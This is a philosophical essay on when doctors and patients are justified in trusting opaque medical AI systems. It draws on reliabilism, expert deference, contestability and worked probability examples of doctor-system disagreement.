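Some externalists accept that Norman and Truetemp have knowledge, though it is harder to accept that their beliefs are justified. In 1988 Goldman tried to accommodate both reactions by distinguishing two kinds of justification. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a belief is strongly justified if the process that produced it is in fact reliable, and weakly justified if the believer's community considers the process reliable and she has no reason to disagree. Norman has only strong justification, while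 someone who trusts astrology in a society of astrologers has only weak justification. The distinction describes these cases well, but accepting it means conceding to BonJour that Norman lacks something worth having.

We can find out what that is by changing the examples. Suppose Norman spends a year recording 300 beliefs of this sort in a notebook and checking each against the newspapers, and 294 turn out to be true. When he next believes that the President is in New York, it is no longer irrational of him to trust the belief. He still has no idea how clairvoyance works or why New York came to mind rather than Chicago. Meeting the modest demand was therefore enough, even though the strong one remained unmet. Reliabilists can agree. In a note about an imaginary world where wishful thinking usually comes true, Goldman calls it "quite unproblematic and straightforward" that people there are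 justified if they have learned this from experience and base their beliefs on it.

Suppose an engineer instead tells Truetemp that the sensor in his head has a resistance of 112 ohms and that a chip used a certain formula to convert this into 31 degrees, but does not say whether anyone has checked the sensor or the formula. Truetemp can now say exactly how he came to believe that it is 31 degrees. He still cannot say whether to keep believing it, because for that he needs evidence that the sensor and formula give correct temperatures, which is again evidence of reliability.

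Anyone who tries to meet the strong demand with a second program that shows what drove the first one's output faces a similar difficulty. Durán and Jongsma (2021) raise it in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, their defense of opaque medical AI. Suppose a doctor looks at a heat map meant to show why a system called a mole cancerous. She needs some reason to think the map is accurate, and the program that drew it may be as opaque as the system. Durán and Jongsma conclude that transparency only moves the problem from one algorithm to another. That conclusion is too strong if the model is a short decision tree, which she can simply read. People could also test the mapping program, as they test a diagnostic one, but then she would be relying on a tested tool, and she would meet the strong demand only by first meeting the modest one for that tool.

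The cases of Norman and Truetemp therefore support the modest demand at most, and a reliabilist can resist even that. Perhaps the two are unjustified only because ordinary adults have reason to distrust beliefs with no apparent source, and a person without such a reason would need no positive evidence. Goldman considered requiring a believer to have a second, reliably formed belief that the first came from a reliable process, but rejected the idea because animals and young children would then have no justified beliefs. His objection matters less for AI, since the people who consult diagnostic systems are adults who can ask for a test report. Zalabardo, in *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem*, disputes the verdict itself, arguing that BonJour's case against externalism depends on a questionable view of what makes a believer rational and responsible. *Spectrum Epistemology*, a thesis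 on BonJour's debate with Goldman, takes the middle position that a reliable process alone makes Norman's belief rational but not justified.

People who can reliably sort newly hatched chicks by sex, but cannot say how they do it, pose a further problem for the strong demand. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many find it plausible that such a person knows which chicks are male. If she does, she has knowledge without grasping even her own reasons, and it would be odd to hold a machine to a higher standard for belief than its user's own mind.

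### The deceived duplicate

Another objection reverses the case of Norman, whose belief seems unjustified even though a reliable process produced it. The victim of an evil demon forms beliefs through an unreliable process, yet they seem justified. Stewart Cohen came up with this "new evil demon problem" and first published it with Lehrer in 1983. Graham's *The New Evil Demon Problem at 40* replaces the demon with a computer. Norma walks around a park and forms true beliefs about what she sees. Vicki is her psychological duplicate and has the same experiences, but she is floating in a vat and a computer is feeding her false experiences. Nearly all her beliefs about her surroundings are false, and she has no way to find out. Internalists say that Vicki is as justified as Norma because both respond properly to the same experiences. If so, a belief can be justified without coming from a reliable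 process.

Graham calls one reply "heroic". It denies that Vicki is justified, on the ground that justification is supposed to be a good route to the truth and her beliefs have no chance of being true. Those who give this reply usually grant that she is rational, and they think that internalists have confused the two. (One of the three philosophers Graham lists as its defenders, Sanford Goldberg, has since changed his mind.)

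Other reliabilists agree that Vicki is justified and look for circumstances in which her way of forming beliefs would be reliable. One of Goldman's proposals was that a process justifies beliefs in any world if it is reliable in the actual world, as perception is. Another was that it must be reliable in "normal worlds", those that fit our general beliefs about the actual world. Both proposals imply that Vicki is justified. But a distant world could have clairvoyance waves, which its inhabitants detect as accurately as we detect light. The beliefs they form this way seem justified, although clairvoyance isn't reliable in our world or in normal worlds. Goldman gave up the normal-worlds version two years after publishing it, partly because of this example. Ernest Sosa avoids the problem by taking "the actual world" to mean the speaker's world, so that the inhabitants speak truly when they call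 their own beliefs justified. But as Graham notes, we would then speak falsely if we said the same thing about them.

Goldman's distinction between strong and weak justification is less ambitious but may be enough here, since Vicki can have weak justification without having strong justification. The same is true of the doctor whose test report contained made-up figures.

Whatever the right verdict, Vicki does not help the strong demand. She knows nothing about how her visual system works, and neither does Norma, but internalists call both of them justified. They don't even require the two women to have evidence that their eyesight is reliable, only that they have no reason to doubt it. Whether a doctor may take an AI system's output at face value in the same way is a further question. People cannot avoid trusting their senses, but they can wait for a program's test results, and Truetemp suggests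 that they should. (How good those results must be is a separate matter.)

### Knowing that an answer is right and understanding why

A person can know that an answer is right without understanding why. Alison Hills argued in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) that this difference is especially important in ethics. In her example, Eleanor enjoys eating meat but has begun to wonder whether it is wrong. Instead of thinking it through, she asks a friend, who says that it is, and she believes this because she knows the friend is normally reliable. Hills allows that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but not that she understands why. To understand, Eleanor would have to be able to explain in her own words what makes it wrong, and to draw the right conclusion when the reasons are different. If someone asks her about eating an animal that lived well and died in an accident,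 she has to go back to her friend.

Hills thinks we have reason not to settle for deference on moral questions. If Eleanor gives up meat only because her friend said she should, she does the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right, and she can't justify herself to anyone who asks. A good reply is that if the friend really is the better judge, Eleanor will do wrong less often by listening to her, and the animals gain nothing from Eleanor's understanding. It may be best for Eleanor to defer at first and think through the reasons later.

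Some of the oddness of moral deference may have a simpler cause. Doctors can test a diagnostic system against thousands of confirmed diagnoses, but nobody has a set of confirmed moral answers against which to test a friend or a machine. The modest demand is therefore hard to meet in ethics. This can't be the whole explanation, because Eleanor knows her friend is reliable, and her deference still seems to lack something that isn't missing when a sailor takes the time of high tide from a table.

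So Hills provides an argument for the strong demand, but as a condition on understanding and acting well, not on justified belief. The argument also supports only one reading of that demand. The reasons Eleanor lacks are the ones that make eating meat wrong, such as the suffering of animals. In the terms used earlier for explanations, she needs an argument, not a report of how her friend reached the conclusion. Her friend may have read a bad book that happened to reach the right conclusion, and could still give Eleanor a good argument for it.

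### From a justified belief to a decision

Durán and Jongsma themselves deny that a physician may act on an output just because she is justified in trusting it. They hold that she needs reliable knowledge that a treatment is likely to help the patient, but call this "necessary but not sufficient" and say she must also deliberate about what it would be desirable to do. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (2021), Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues find some of these arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear. They also stress that being justified in believing something differs from being justified in acting on it.

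Sarcoidosis, for example, often clears up without treatment, and steroids, the usual drugs for it, can cause weight gain and diabetes. So a doctor who is certain of the diagnosis still has to decide whether to treat it. She needs to know how ill the patient is, how the disease tends to develop and how much the patient minds the side effects. An account of how the system recognized the disease might include none of this. She lacks further reasons for or against treatment, so the gap between belief and action does not by itself support either demand.

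Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, reach a compatible conclusion from mostly military examples. They think people can use an opaque system responsibly if they have good judgment and know enough about what the system does. In one of their cases, a security system flags a man as a threat, and an officer checks the video and sees that he is unarmed. She corrects the mistake without finding out why the system made it. She could do this only because the video showed that he had no weapon and she had time to look. A doctor may have no equally easy way to check a diagnosis.

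### Treatment that makes sense to the patient

Many systems recommend treatments as well as diagnose, so their outputs already depend on how someone has weighed the considerations for and against a treatment. Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024), in *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, argue that such recommendations must be justifiable to the patient. They describe Alice, who has advanced cancer and months to live, and who wants to see her granddaughter's birth in six months. Her physician, Bob, thinks chemotherapy is the better option for her, but an algorithm recommends palliative care, which aims at comfort, and no one can say why. The algorithm is designed to maximize quality-adjusted life years, which count a year in poor health for less than a year in good health. Studies have shown that its recommendations lead to better outcomes on average than physicians'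 unaided judgment, so Bob recommends palliative care.

Muralidharan and colleagues assume the algorithm is reliable. They object that Alice cannot tell whether the recommendation fits what she cares about. It may reflect a prediction that chemotherapy would not keep her alive until the birth, in which case she might agree with it. Or chemotherapy might give her the six months at the cost of some discomfort, which she would gladly accept. If Bob just follows the algorithm, Alice will spend her last months according to a measure she never chose.

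Muralidharan and colleagues give a case against the view that Alice only needs good evidence that the recommendation suits her. A physician who knows which option is best chooses it for his patient and says, "Trust me, I have known you for the past thirty years". She has every reason to believe him, so she has the evidence this view requires. Muralidharan and colleagues still find his conduct authoritarian, because he decided about her body without engaging her own ability to think about it. This is a strong argument that a physician must offer reasons, but it does not show that the patient must grasp them. A frightened patient who has heard that she can have the reasons, and who says "You decide", has also made a choice about her own body.

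Designers could instead ask patients for their preferences and feed these into the algorithm. Muralidharan and colleagues doubt this would be enough. A form that covered everything a patient might care about would be too long to fill in, and a short one would miss things like the birth of a grandchild. Preferences also change. A patient who does not want six more months of suffering may change her mind when she learns that her daughter is pregnant.

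They propose a second program, called Justifiable AI, that generates one or more arguments for the first program's recommendation and states the values behind them. For Alice, it might generate the argument that chemotherapy would add only six months and make her life moderately worse. Bob checks the medical claims. Alice replies that six months is exactly what she wants, and she and Bob reject the recommendation.

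The arguments need not describe how the first program worked. Muralidharan and colleagues imagine a patient named Hal, for whom palliative care is best, although the algorithm recommended it largely because he plays badminton. In the training data, palliative care happened to score well for badminton players. If Hal learns this, he may reject good advice and choose a treatment that makes him worse off. If he instead learns that chemotherapy would cause nausea and mouth sores and extend his life only briefly, and he loves food, he has a good reason to accept the advice. Muralidharan and colleagues compare him to an opponent of slavery who learns that others oppose it for bad reasons and has no cause to change his mind.

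They seem right that Hal can decide well without the report. They are less convincing when they suggest that withholding it would not be paternalistic because it is irrelevant. The fact about badminton undercuts the algorithm's output as evidence that palliative care is best for Hal. His physician should want to know it, because she may be relying on that output for the predictions in the argument. The argument also needs careful checking, because a program that can write a persuasive case for any recommendation will also write one for bad recommendations. One precaution would be to ask the program for the best case for chemotherapy as well. Experiments are needed to find out whether explanations like these help people catch errors.

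### Two treatments with the same survival rate

A hypothetical case can help show how much a patient needs to grasp. Ruth, who repairs watches, has just had surgery for cancer. An AI system predicts that she has an 80% chance of surviving five years with either of two drugs. Drug A has a 30% chance of leaving her with numb fingers, and drug B has a 30% chance of damaging her hearing. The system recommends drug A.

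Since survival is the same, the recommendation depends entirely on how bad the two side effects are. Suppose the designers scored side effects from 0, for no loss, to 1, for a loss as bad as death, and used average ratings from a survey. Numb fingers got 0.06 and damaged hearing got 0.10. The expected loss is 0.30 × 0.06 = 0.018 with drug A and 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.030 with drug B, so drug A is better. But numb fingers would end Ruth's working life. She would rate them at 0.25 and damaged hearing at 0.08, which gives 0.075 for drug A and 0.024 for drug B, so drug B is clearly better for her.

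The system has predicted everything correctly. Testing it on 10,000 more patients would not expose a mistake if the testers counted a recommendation as right whenever it had the lower expected loss according to the survey's ratings. If Ruth hears only that a very reliable system recommends drug A, she can't discover that it is the wrong drug for her. She needs to know the reasons for the recommendation, so this case supports the strong demand.

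She nonetheless needs only the two survival figures, the two risks and the ratings. She doesn't need to know how a neural network turned her scans and blood tests into "80%", because her values have no bearing on that number. It is enough that she or her doctor has good reason to think the predictions reliable. Designers can state the values behind a recommendation without exposing the computation behind the predictions, and this is the best reply to those who think that respect for patients rules out opaque systems.

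The reply is less simple if nobody wrote the ratings down. If a network learned to recommend drugs from doctors' past choices, its designers may not know how it balances fingers against hearing. As Muralidharan and colleagues point out, someone can know what a system was trained to maximize without knowing how it weighs things in a given case. But the doctor could ignore the recommendation and ask only for the predicted outcomes, which Ruth could weigh for herself. Muralidharan and colleagues answer that systems such as Watson for Oncology already issue recommendations that depend on values, and that this is unlikely to stop. That is a reason to change what these systems produce, rather than to make the network's workings understandable. They also suggest that someone should be able to understand why even a purely medical prediction meets the right standards, though they leave open what this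 would involve.

The literature on informed consent contains the same division. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications and found no consensus on whether medical AI must be explainable. On consent, they distinguish understanding the underlying mechanisms from understanding the potential benefits and harms. They also compare opaque AI with the diagnosis of idiopathic diseases, whose causes are unknown. A patient with such a disease can still give informed consent to a treatment if she understands its likely benefits and harms.

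### Contesting a decision

Ruth and her doctor want the same thing, but a person turned down by a bank or an employer may be facing an opponent. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) considers what such a person needs. It defines contestability as providing her with information she can use as grounds for demanding that the decision be revoked. The information must show a serious possibility of error, enough to start a review, but need not prove the decision wrong.

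Huang and Grote separate this from the question of whether an institution is justified in using a model at all. For that, experts test the model, and the public is entitled to an assurance that they have done so properly. A good overall record does not answer a person who thinks that the model is wrong about her. If it is 95% accurate, she has to argue that she is probably among the 5%. (Another philosopher, Dishaw, holds that even the justification of a decision must convey the reasons for that particular decision, which is closer to the strong demand.)

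Sometimes a person can find the mistake in an automated decision without being given reasons for it. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, a bank's automated system refuses Aisha a mortgage because her debts are too high for her income, but the bank's figures are out of date. The easiest way to find the mistake is to show her the record and ask whether it is correct.

In another example, a model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and he learns that it would not have made this prediction if he ate meat. Vegan diets often contain less iron, and a lack of iron can cause anemia and tiredness. But Yaojun has thalassemia, an inherited blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much iron, so this reasoning does not apply to him. Huang and Grote take this as evidence that he is one of the model's mistakes. However, thalassemia can itself cause anemia and tiredness,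 so the prediction may still be true even though Yaojun has undercut the apparent reason for it. He has good grounds for a review, but it might well confirm that he is at high risk.

In discrimination cases, by contrast, the actual causes of a decision matter even if someone can produce a good argument for it. Suppose an employer's model rejects Kenji, who would have got the job if he had either had one more year of experience or been white. The employer can truthfully say that he has little experience, and this may be a respectable reason to prefer someone else, but it does not answer his complaint. Huang and Grote hold that he may contest the decision because his race made a difference to it, even if some other factor was the main reason. Unlike Hal, then, Kenji needs a report of what actually caused the decision.

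This argument is the clearest support for reading the strong demand as requiring a person to learn what in fact produced an output, but it supports only part of that reading. Kenji needs to know whether one change in his application would have changed the result, and someone can find this out by running the model again with that change, without looking inside. He needs the reasons because he has a claim to fair treatment, and the argument does not show that he must grasp them before he can justifiably believe what a model predicts about him.

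The right facts may be hard to get. A model might reject a woman who is not white, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept a white man with the same record. To rule out discrimination, someone would have to test every combination of characteristics. Two characteristics with two values each require three tests, and ten require 1,023. The employer can also choose which results to disclose, and has a strong incentive to mention the missing year of experience.

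Huang and Grote therefore propose letting applicants put a limited number of their own questions to the model, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the field. The number is limited because enough answers could let someone reconstruct the model or infer private information from it. Applicants may also not know what to ask. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for service jobs through a system that took personality tests into account, and his case led to a discrimination lawsuit. He might not have realized that his illness had anything to do with the test. Once he suspected a connection, he would have needed to know whether a better score would have got him an interview. He would also have needed evidence that his illness had lowered his score and that it did not affect his work. For the second, he had reports from earlier jobs, which no explanation of the model could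 have supplied.

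## What a person must know before deferring

Long before anyone built an opaque diagnostic system, philosophers were asking how a layperson can reasonably believe an expert whose reasons she cannot follow. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) starts from a list of ordinary beliefs that Hardwig held without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that nuclear power plants are not safe enough. He might have been able to gather the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but nobody lives long enough to gather it for all of them.

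Hardwig holds that a patient is rationally justified in believing a diagnosis if she has good reasons to believe that her cardiologist has good reasons for it. He thinks this is true even if she has done none of the research, could never learn to do it and would not understand the cardiologist's reasons if she heard them. If he were wrong, much of what people believe in any complex culture would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their culture learned more.

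Hardwig adds that the patient's reasons for trusting the cardiologist show that he knows what he is talking about, but they do not strengthen the case for the diagnosis. A chain of people who rely on one another must therefore end with someone who has evidence for the diagnosis.

This fits opaque AI badly. The doctor relies on the engineers, and the engineers rely on a test showing that the system is usually right. Perhaps nobody in this chain has enough evidence about the patient's lungs to diagnose sarcoidosis, and it is doubtful that a neural network has reasons in Hardwig's sense. But a thermometer has no reasons either, and people justifiably believe its readings. It seems better to give up the claim about evidence. If a system is usually right when it outputs "sarcoidosis", that output makes sarcoidosis more likely, and whatever makes a conclusion more likely is evidence for it.

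Hardwig also argues that thinking for oneself can be irrational. A patient who reads up on her symptoms and then makes her own diagnosis will usually do worse than her doctor. She can check the doctor by asking other doctors, but then she depends on them. Hardwig thinks that even a lesser expert's opinion will be better than hers. The argument is strong for laypeople but weaker for a doctor consulting an AI system, because the doctor is an expert too and may know something that the system missed.

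### Finding out about a source

Hardwig doubted that laypeople could expose any but the most obvious quacks, and later called their trust in experts blind. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) objects that this seems to make such trust unjustified, and gives examples in which a listener is not blind. In one, a stranger in the street tells you a sophisticated mathematical proposition. You have much better reason to believe it if you recognize him as a professor of mathematics than if he is nine years old. In another, you sit in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone describes the passing traffic. You then open your eyes and see that he is wearing a blindfold. You can tell that these facts matter without understanding the proposition's proof or looking at the cars.

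Some philosophers, including Tyler Burge and Richard Foley, think people may believe what others tell them by default, without evidence that the speaker is reliable. Goldman points out, without trying to refute them, that this default is useless when two experts contradict each other, since nobody can reasonably believe both. The novice then needs evidence about the experts. Goldman compares her to a juror choosing between two eyewitnesses. The juror did not see the crime, but she can find out whether each witness was there and how good his eyesight is. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* agrees that a novice has little hope of settling a technical dispute by studying the issue herself, because the experts' training gives them too great an advantage. However, it recommends giving up the problem as Goldman posed it.

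A diagnostic system is in one way easier to assess than a human expert, because a hospital can run it on a thousand old cases in an afternoon and compare its outputs with the confirmed diagnoses. The same test would be impractical with a specialist. But trust also depends on honesty, which is why a juror wants to know whether a witness is honest as well as knowledgeable. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) notes that philosophers have long thought trustworthiness involves morality as well as competence, and says that AI agents should be competent, open to falsification and "epistemically virtuous". Whether or not a program can have virtues, a doctor should want to know if the company that tuned a treatment recommender also sells one of the treatments.

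Before deferring to a source, a person needs to learn how it behaves, which can matter even more than whether its outputs are true. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) holds that a technology has legitimate authority when people sufficiently understand what it can and cannot do, and mentions an AI-enabled washing machine that consistently underestimates how long a cycle will take. Suppose its estimate is always ten minutes too short. Nearly every estimate it displays is then false, so computational reliabilism does not support believing the display. Yet someone who has noticed the pattern can add ten minutes and be justified in believing the result, without knowing why the machine gets it wrong.

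### Combining reliability with evidence

Reliabilists can try to build such knowledge into their theory. *Reliabilism and its Rivals* (Beddor 2026) examines ways to combine reliabilism with evidentialism, the view that a belief is justified if the believer's total evidence supports it. Juan Comesaña has defended one such combination, which roughly requires that the believer base her belief on evidence and that forming that kind of belief on that kind of evidence be reliable. Norman, the clairvoyant, would fail the first requirement because he has no evidence. A tea-leaf reader has evidence of a sort but would fail the second because beliefs based on it are usually false.

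It is less clear what combining reliabilism with an evidence requirement implies for a doctor who trusts a good system out of habit and has never seen a test result. If the output on her screen counts as evidence, her belief is justified as easily as under plain reliabilism, because beliefs based on that system's outputs are mostly true. To avoid that result, the theory must also require evidence about the system. Beddor finds that many existing combinations either fail to solve reliabilism's problems or lose what made it attractive, but is cautiously optimistic that a better one is possible.

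In *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems*, Ferrario (2024) instead applies reliabilism to the user's judgment of the system. This judgment is a credence, a degree of confidence between 0 and 1. A credence is "vindicated" if it equals the objective probability of what it is about, as when someone is 0.5 confident of rain and the chance of rain is 0.5. A doctor's confidence that a system is trustworthy is justified if it comes from a way of assessing systems that tends to produce credences that match or come close to the objective probabilities.

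Ferrario defines that probability by imagining many copies of a system at work in different hospitals. Each copy's level of trustworthiness depends on its accuracy, safety, fairness and so on, and changes as patients and equipment change. The designers set a minimum level, and the probability is the chance that a copy still meets it. Nobody knows this chance exactly, although researchers could estimate it from the system's history of malfunctions and retraining. Doctors can't run thousands of tests before each decision, so they have to rely on things like audits, certification labels and other users' assessments.

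Ferrario also proposes a way to measure the reliability of a method for assessing systems. Suppose the chance is 0.85 and three doctors have credences of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60. On the simplest scoring rule, each doctor's score is 1 minus the size of her error, so the scores are 0.95, 0.95 and 0.75, with an average of 0.88. Ferrario then divides the average by 1 + ε, where the tolerance ε is the largest error that still counts as close enough. The result is 0.80 with a tolerance of 0.1 and 0.59 with a tolerance of 0.5. This step seems like a mistake, or at least hard to interpret, because the same doctors with the same credences look less reliable when a researcher sets a higher tolerance.

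The main idea does not depend on that formula. Suppose a doctor trusts any program with a polished interface and happens to be using an excellent one. On Durán's theory, she is justified in believing its diagnoses. Ferrario's account implies that her confidence in the program is unjustified, because her way of choosing programs would lead her to trust bad ones too. But his account is still externalist, since it would justify the confidence of another doctor who could reliably spot bad software without knowing she had this ability. She would be much like Norman. Ferrario's account therefore comes closer than Durán's to the modest demand that a person have reasons to think the system reliable, but does not quite meet it.

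### Replacing one's own reasons or weighing them

Even with good evidence that a system is reliable, the doctor still has to decide what to do with her own opinion about the patient. Linda Zagzebski holds that when a person recognizes an authority, the authority's belief replaces the person's own reasons instead of being added to them. *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) traces this view to Joseph Raz's "pre-emption thesis" about authority over action. For example, two neighbors might take a dispute about a fence to an arbitrator. Her ruling can settle the dispute only if they stop acting on the reasons she has already weighed.

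*Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) discusses a tension between using evidence to identify an authority and then believing things on its authority. The tension is less serious if we distinguish two kinds of evidence. The doctor must keep her evidence that the system is reliable, or she would have no reason to defer. On Zagzebski's view, she should set aside only her evidence about what is wrong with the patient.

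Jennifer Lackey rejects even this and thinks an expert is better understood as an adviser, whose opinion a person weighs with everything else she knows. One of her objections is that if a cult member replaces his own reasons with his leader's opinions, he has nothing left with which to notice that the leader is a fraud. Zagzebski's defenders can say that a fraud is not a real authority, but the member has no way to tell.

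Philosophers disagree about whether an AI system can be an authority. Rico Hauswald argues that some systems can, because on his functional view an authority is whatever is in a better position to provide reliable knowledge. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, deny that an AI system can be an expert, because expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that these systems lack. They think that a person who has properly made a system her own can form a hybrid agent with it that is both an expert and an authority. A doctor doesn't need to settle this before she believes an output, just as sailors are right to heed a barometer even though it isn't an expert.

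Lange grants that some systems could be authorities but thinks the objections to replacement apply to them with more force. Because a system has a good record, a user may assume that it has already taken her reasons into account. A human expert sometimes hesitates or contradicts herself, which warns the listener, but a system may show no such signs. And a doctor who replaces her own reasons with a system's unexplained output gets no new reasons.

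Lange therefore proposes that a user defer by default, with four exceptions. The user should withhold deference when the question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system, when there is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same error, when a comparably reliable person or system gives a different answer, or when the user has reasons that the system plausibly did not take into account. For instance, the patient might mention that she spent years machining beryllium parts, a job missing from her records. Beryllium can cause a lung disease that looks almost exactly like sarcoidosis, so the doctor should not simply accept the diagnosis.

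Lange presents this rule as an alternative to replacement, but it is closer to replacement than it sounds. If none of the four conditions holds, the doctor simply defers, and the doctor's own reasons play no part. A defender of Zagzebski could also accept most of the exceptions, since an arbitrator's ruling does not replace reasons the arbitrator never heard. Lange's view in *Calibrated Epistemic Deference to Conversational AI in Mental Healthcare* is more clearly one of weighing, in which an output is a reason whose weight is proportional to the system's demonstrated reliability.

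### When the doctor and the system disagree

Suppose an AI system and a doctor each judge whether a patient has a certain disease. The system is right 95% of the time and the doctor 80%, and their errors are independent, meaning that the system is equally likely to be wrong whether or not the doctor is. They disagree when exactly one of them is right. The system alone is right in 19% of cases (0.95 × 0.20), and the doctor alone in 4% (0.05 × 0.80). They therefore disagree in 23% of cases, and the system is right in about 83% of those (0.19/0.23).

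She should accept the system's answer, as the defenders of replacement say, but she should still use her own opinion to judge how likely that answer is to be right. When she and the system agree, their answer is right 0.76/0.77, or 99%, of the time. When they disagree, the system's answer is right 83% of the time. If she ignored her own opinion, she would be 95% confident of every answer. This could easily affect what she does next, because a 17% chance of error might justify another blood test and a 1% chance might not.

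Weighing can also change the answer. The doctor's 80% is an average over easy and hard cases. Suppose she is right 97% of the time when she feels certain, while the system is still right 95% of the time. In these cases, the system is right and she is wrong 0.95 × 0.03 = 0.0285 of the time, and she is right and the system is wrong 0.05 × 0.97 = 0.0485 of the time. When they disagree, the system therefore has only a 37% chance of being right, so she should trust her own judgment.

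All this assumes that she knows how good the system is. Suppose instead that, on her evidence, the system is equally likely to be right 95% or 60% of the time. If the rate is 60%, the system alone is right in 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12 of cases and the doctor alone in 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.32. Averaged over both rates, the system alone is right in 0.155 of cases and the doctor alone in 0.18. When they disagree in an ordinary case, the chance that the system is right is now 0.155/0.335, or 46%, and she should lean slightly toward her own answer. The disagreement also lowers the chance that the system is the 95% one from 50% to 34%, because a poor system would disagree with her more often.

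Now suppose the system is in fact the good one. If she defers whenever they disagree, she will be right 83% of the time, but her evidence gives her no reason to expect this. Durán's definition counts her belief as justified because the system is reliable. Anyone who makes the modest demand will say she was lucky. The modest demand seems right here, and a reliabilist can accept it, because her belief fails the condition Goldman added to handle the case of Jones. Had she weighed her evidence, she would have kept her own opinion. The two sides still disagree about a doctor who has no evidence either way and has never thought about it.

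The demand is also cheap to meet. Suppose she tries the system on ten patients whose diagnoses other doctors have confirmed, and it gets nine right. A system with a 95% rate is about eight times as likely to produce that result as one with a 60% rate. She should now be 89% confident that she has the good system, and when she next disagrees with it, the chance that it is right is 72%. She has learned nothing about how it works. (The ten patients must resemble the next one, and a system's reliability can vary from one kind of patient to another.)

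Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, considers the suggestion that a doctor who disagrees with an opaque system should defer to whichever of them is more reliable, and replies that nobody may know which that is. Doctors are often in this position. The system may do better across the whole population while the doctor does better among her own patients. Hatherley adds that studies claiming to show AI beating experts have often turned out to exaggerate. The rule is useless to someone who lacks the comparison, but this is no objection to deferring when the evidence is good, as it now is in some narrow tasks.

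A doctor's evidence can also go out of date. If the system is updated, her ten confirmed patients are evidence about the earlier version. Hatherley points out that an updated system may give a patient a different diagnosis from the one it gave an earlier patient with the same symptoms and history, and that the newer diagnosis is not always better.

### Shared mistakes

The errors of doctors and AI systems are rarely independent. A blurred scan can mislead both, and a system that learned from doctors' diagnoses may have learned their mistakes. Throughout the table, the system's accuracy is 95% and the doctor's is 80%, and only the share of patients they both get wrong changes. If their errors are independent, that share is 1%.

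| Both wrong | System right when they disagree | Shared answer right when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0% of cases | 80% | 100% |
| 1% (independent) | 83% | 99% |
| 3% | 89% | 96% |
| 5% | 100% | 94% |

In every row, the system is more likely than the doctor to be right when they disagree. Correlation mostly changes how strongly their agreement supports the diagnosis. In the last row, the doctor is wrong about every patient whom the system gets wrong, so her agreement adds no support. If a hospital required her to sign off on each diagnosis, it would have someone to hold responsible, but she would never catch a mistake.

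A doctor who sees the system's output before making up her own mind may agree with it partly because she saw it. Writing down her diagnosis first would make her judgment more independent, but it would not remove a bias that the system had already learned from doctors like her.

Philosophers have argued about a similar problem with human experts. Goldman warned novices against trusting a view because more experts hold it, on the principle that a further expert adds nothing if his opinion is not independent of the first one's. Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that this principle is not true in general, and he seems to be right. Suppose a system is right 95% of the time, and a radiologist endorses all of its correct outputs and 70% of its wrong ones, because she objects only to obvious blunders. Her opinion is far from independent, but the outputs she endorses are right 0.95/0.985, or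 about 96%, of the time. Two copies of the same program, however, would give the same answer to the same scan whether that answer was right or wrong, so the second copy would add nothing.

### Whether people improve on the system

A doctor and a system together often do worse than the system alone, though they should do at least as well if the doctor weighs its outputs optimally. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, report a 2024 meta-analysis of more than 100 studies by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. People with AI assistance frequently did better than people without it, but on average they did not beat whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. They did significantly worse than that on prediction tasks, but did better on creative tasks, such as making images or writing text.

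The disagreement case may help explain why it is so hard to improve on a good system. Suppose the doctor sees 1,000 patients, feels certain about 200 of them, and overrules the system only in those 200 cases. If she is right 97% of the time when certain, she gets 194 right, where the system would have got 190. Together they get 954 of the 1,000 right, and the system alone gets 950. But if she is modestly overconfident, and is right only 90% of the time when she feels certain, she gets 180 right and the total falls to 940, a loss of 10 compared with the earlier gain of 4.

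The meta-analysis covers systems that are now at least two years old. As systems improve, people can add less. If the system in this example were right 99% of the time, even a perfect doctor could correct only ten of its answers. To avoid doing harm, she would have to be right more than 99% of the time when she overruled it. She would be most useful where she had information that the system could not get, such as the patient's years of work with beryllium.

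Updates make it even harder to know when to defer. Hatherley describes research by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, who found that people learn by experience when to rely on a system, and that an update can undermine what they have learned. The combined accuracy of person and system dropped sharply after an update and recovered as users adjusted. In a hospital, patients would suffer from the lower accuracy during that adjustment, even if the new version were better on its own.

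A person and an AI system achieve complementarity when they make fewer errors together than either would alone. Ferrario and colleagues argue that this is a poor goal. Nobody can measure it until the right answers are known, so a doctor cannot use it to decide how to treat her current patient. It is also relative. If a student is right 60% of the time, a chatbot is right 55% of the time, and together they are right 65% of the time, they achieve complementarity but are still wrong about a third of the time. Good overall results can also hide bad ones for a particular group of patients.

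They propose treating past complementarity as one of computational reliabilism's indicators. Reliability is now a property of the whole process in which a person consults a system under fixed rules, and the question is whether a third party, such as a patient, is justified in believing the result. Complementarity is evidence that the process is reliable, but it is not sufficient, as the example of the student and the chatbot shows. It isn't necessary either. If a system never made a mistake, no one could improve on it, and a doctor who repeated its answers would be perfectly reliable.

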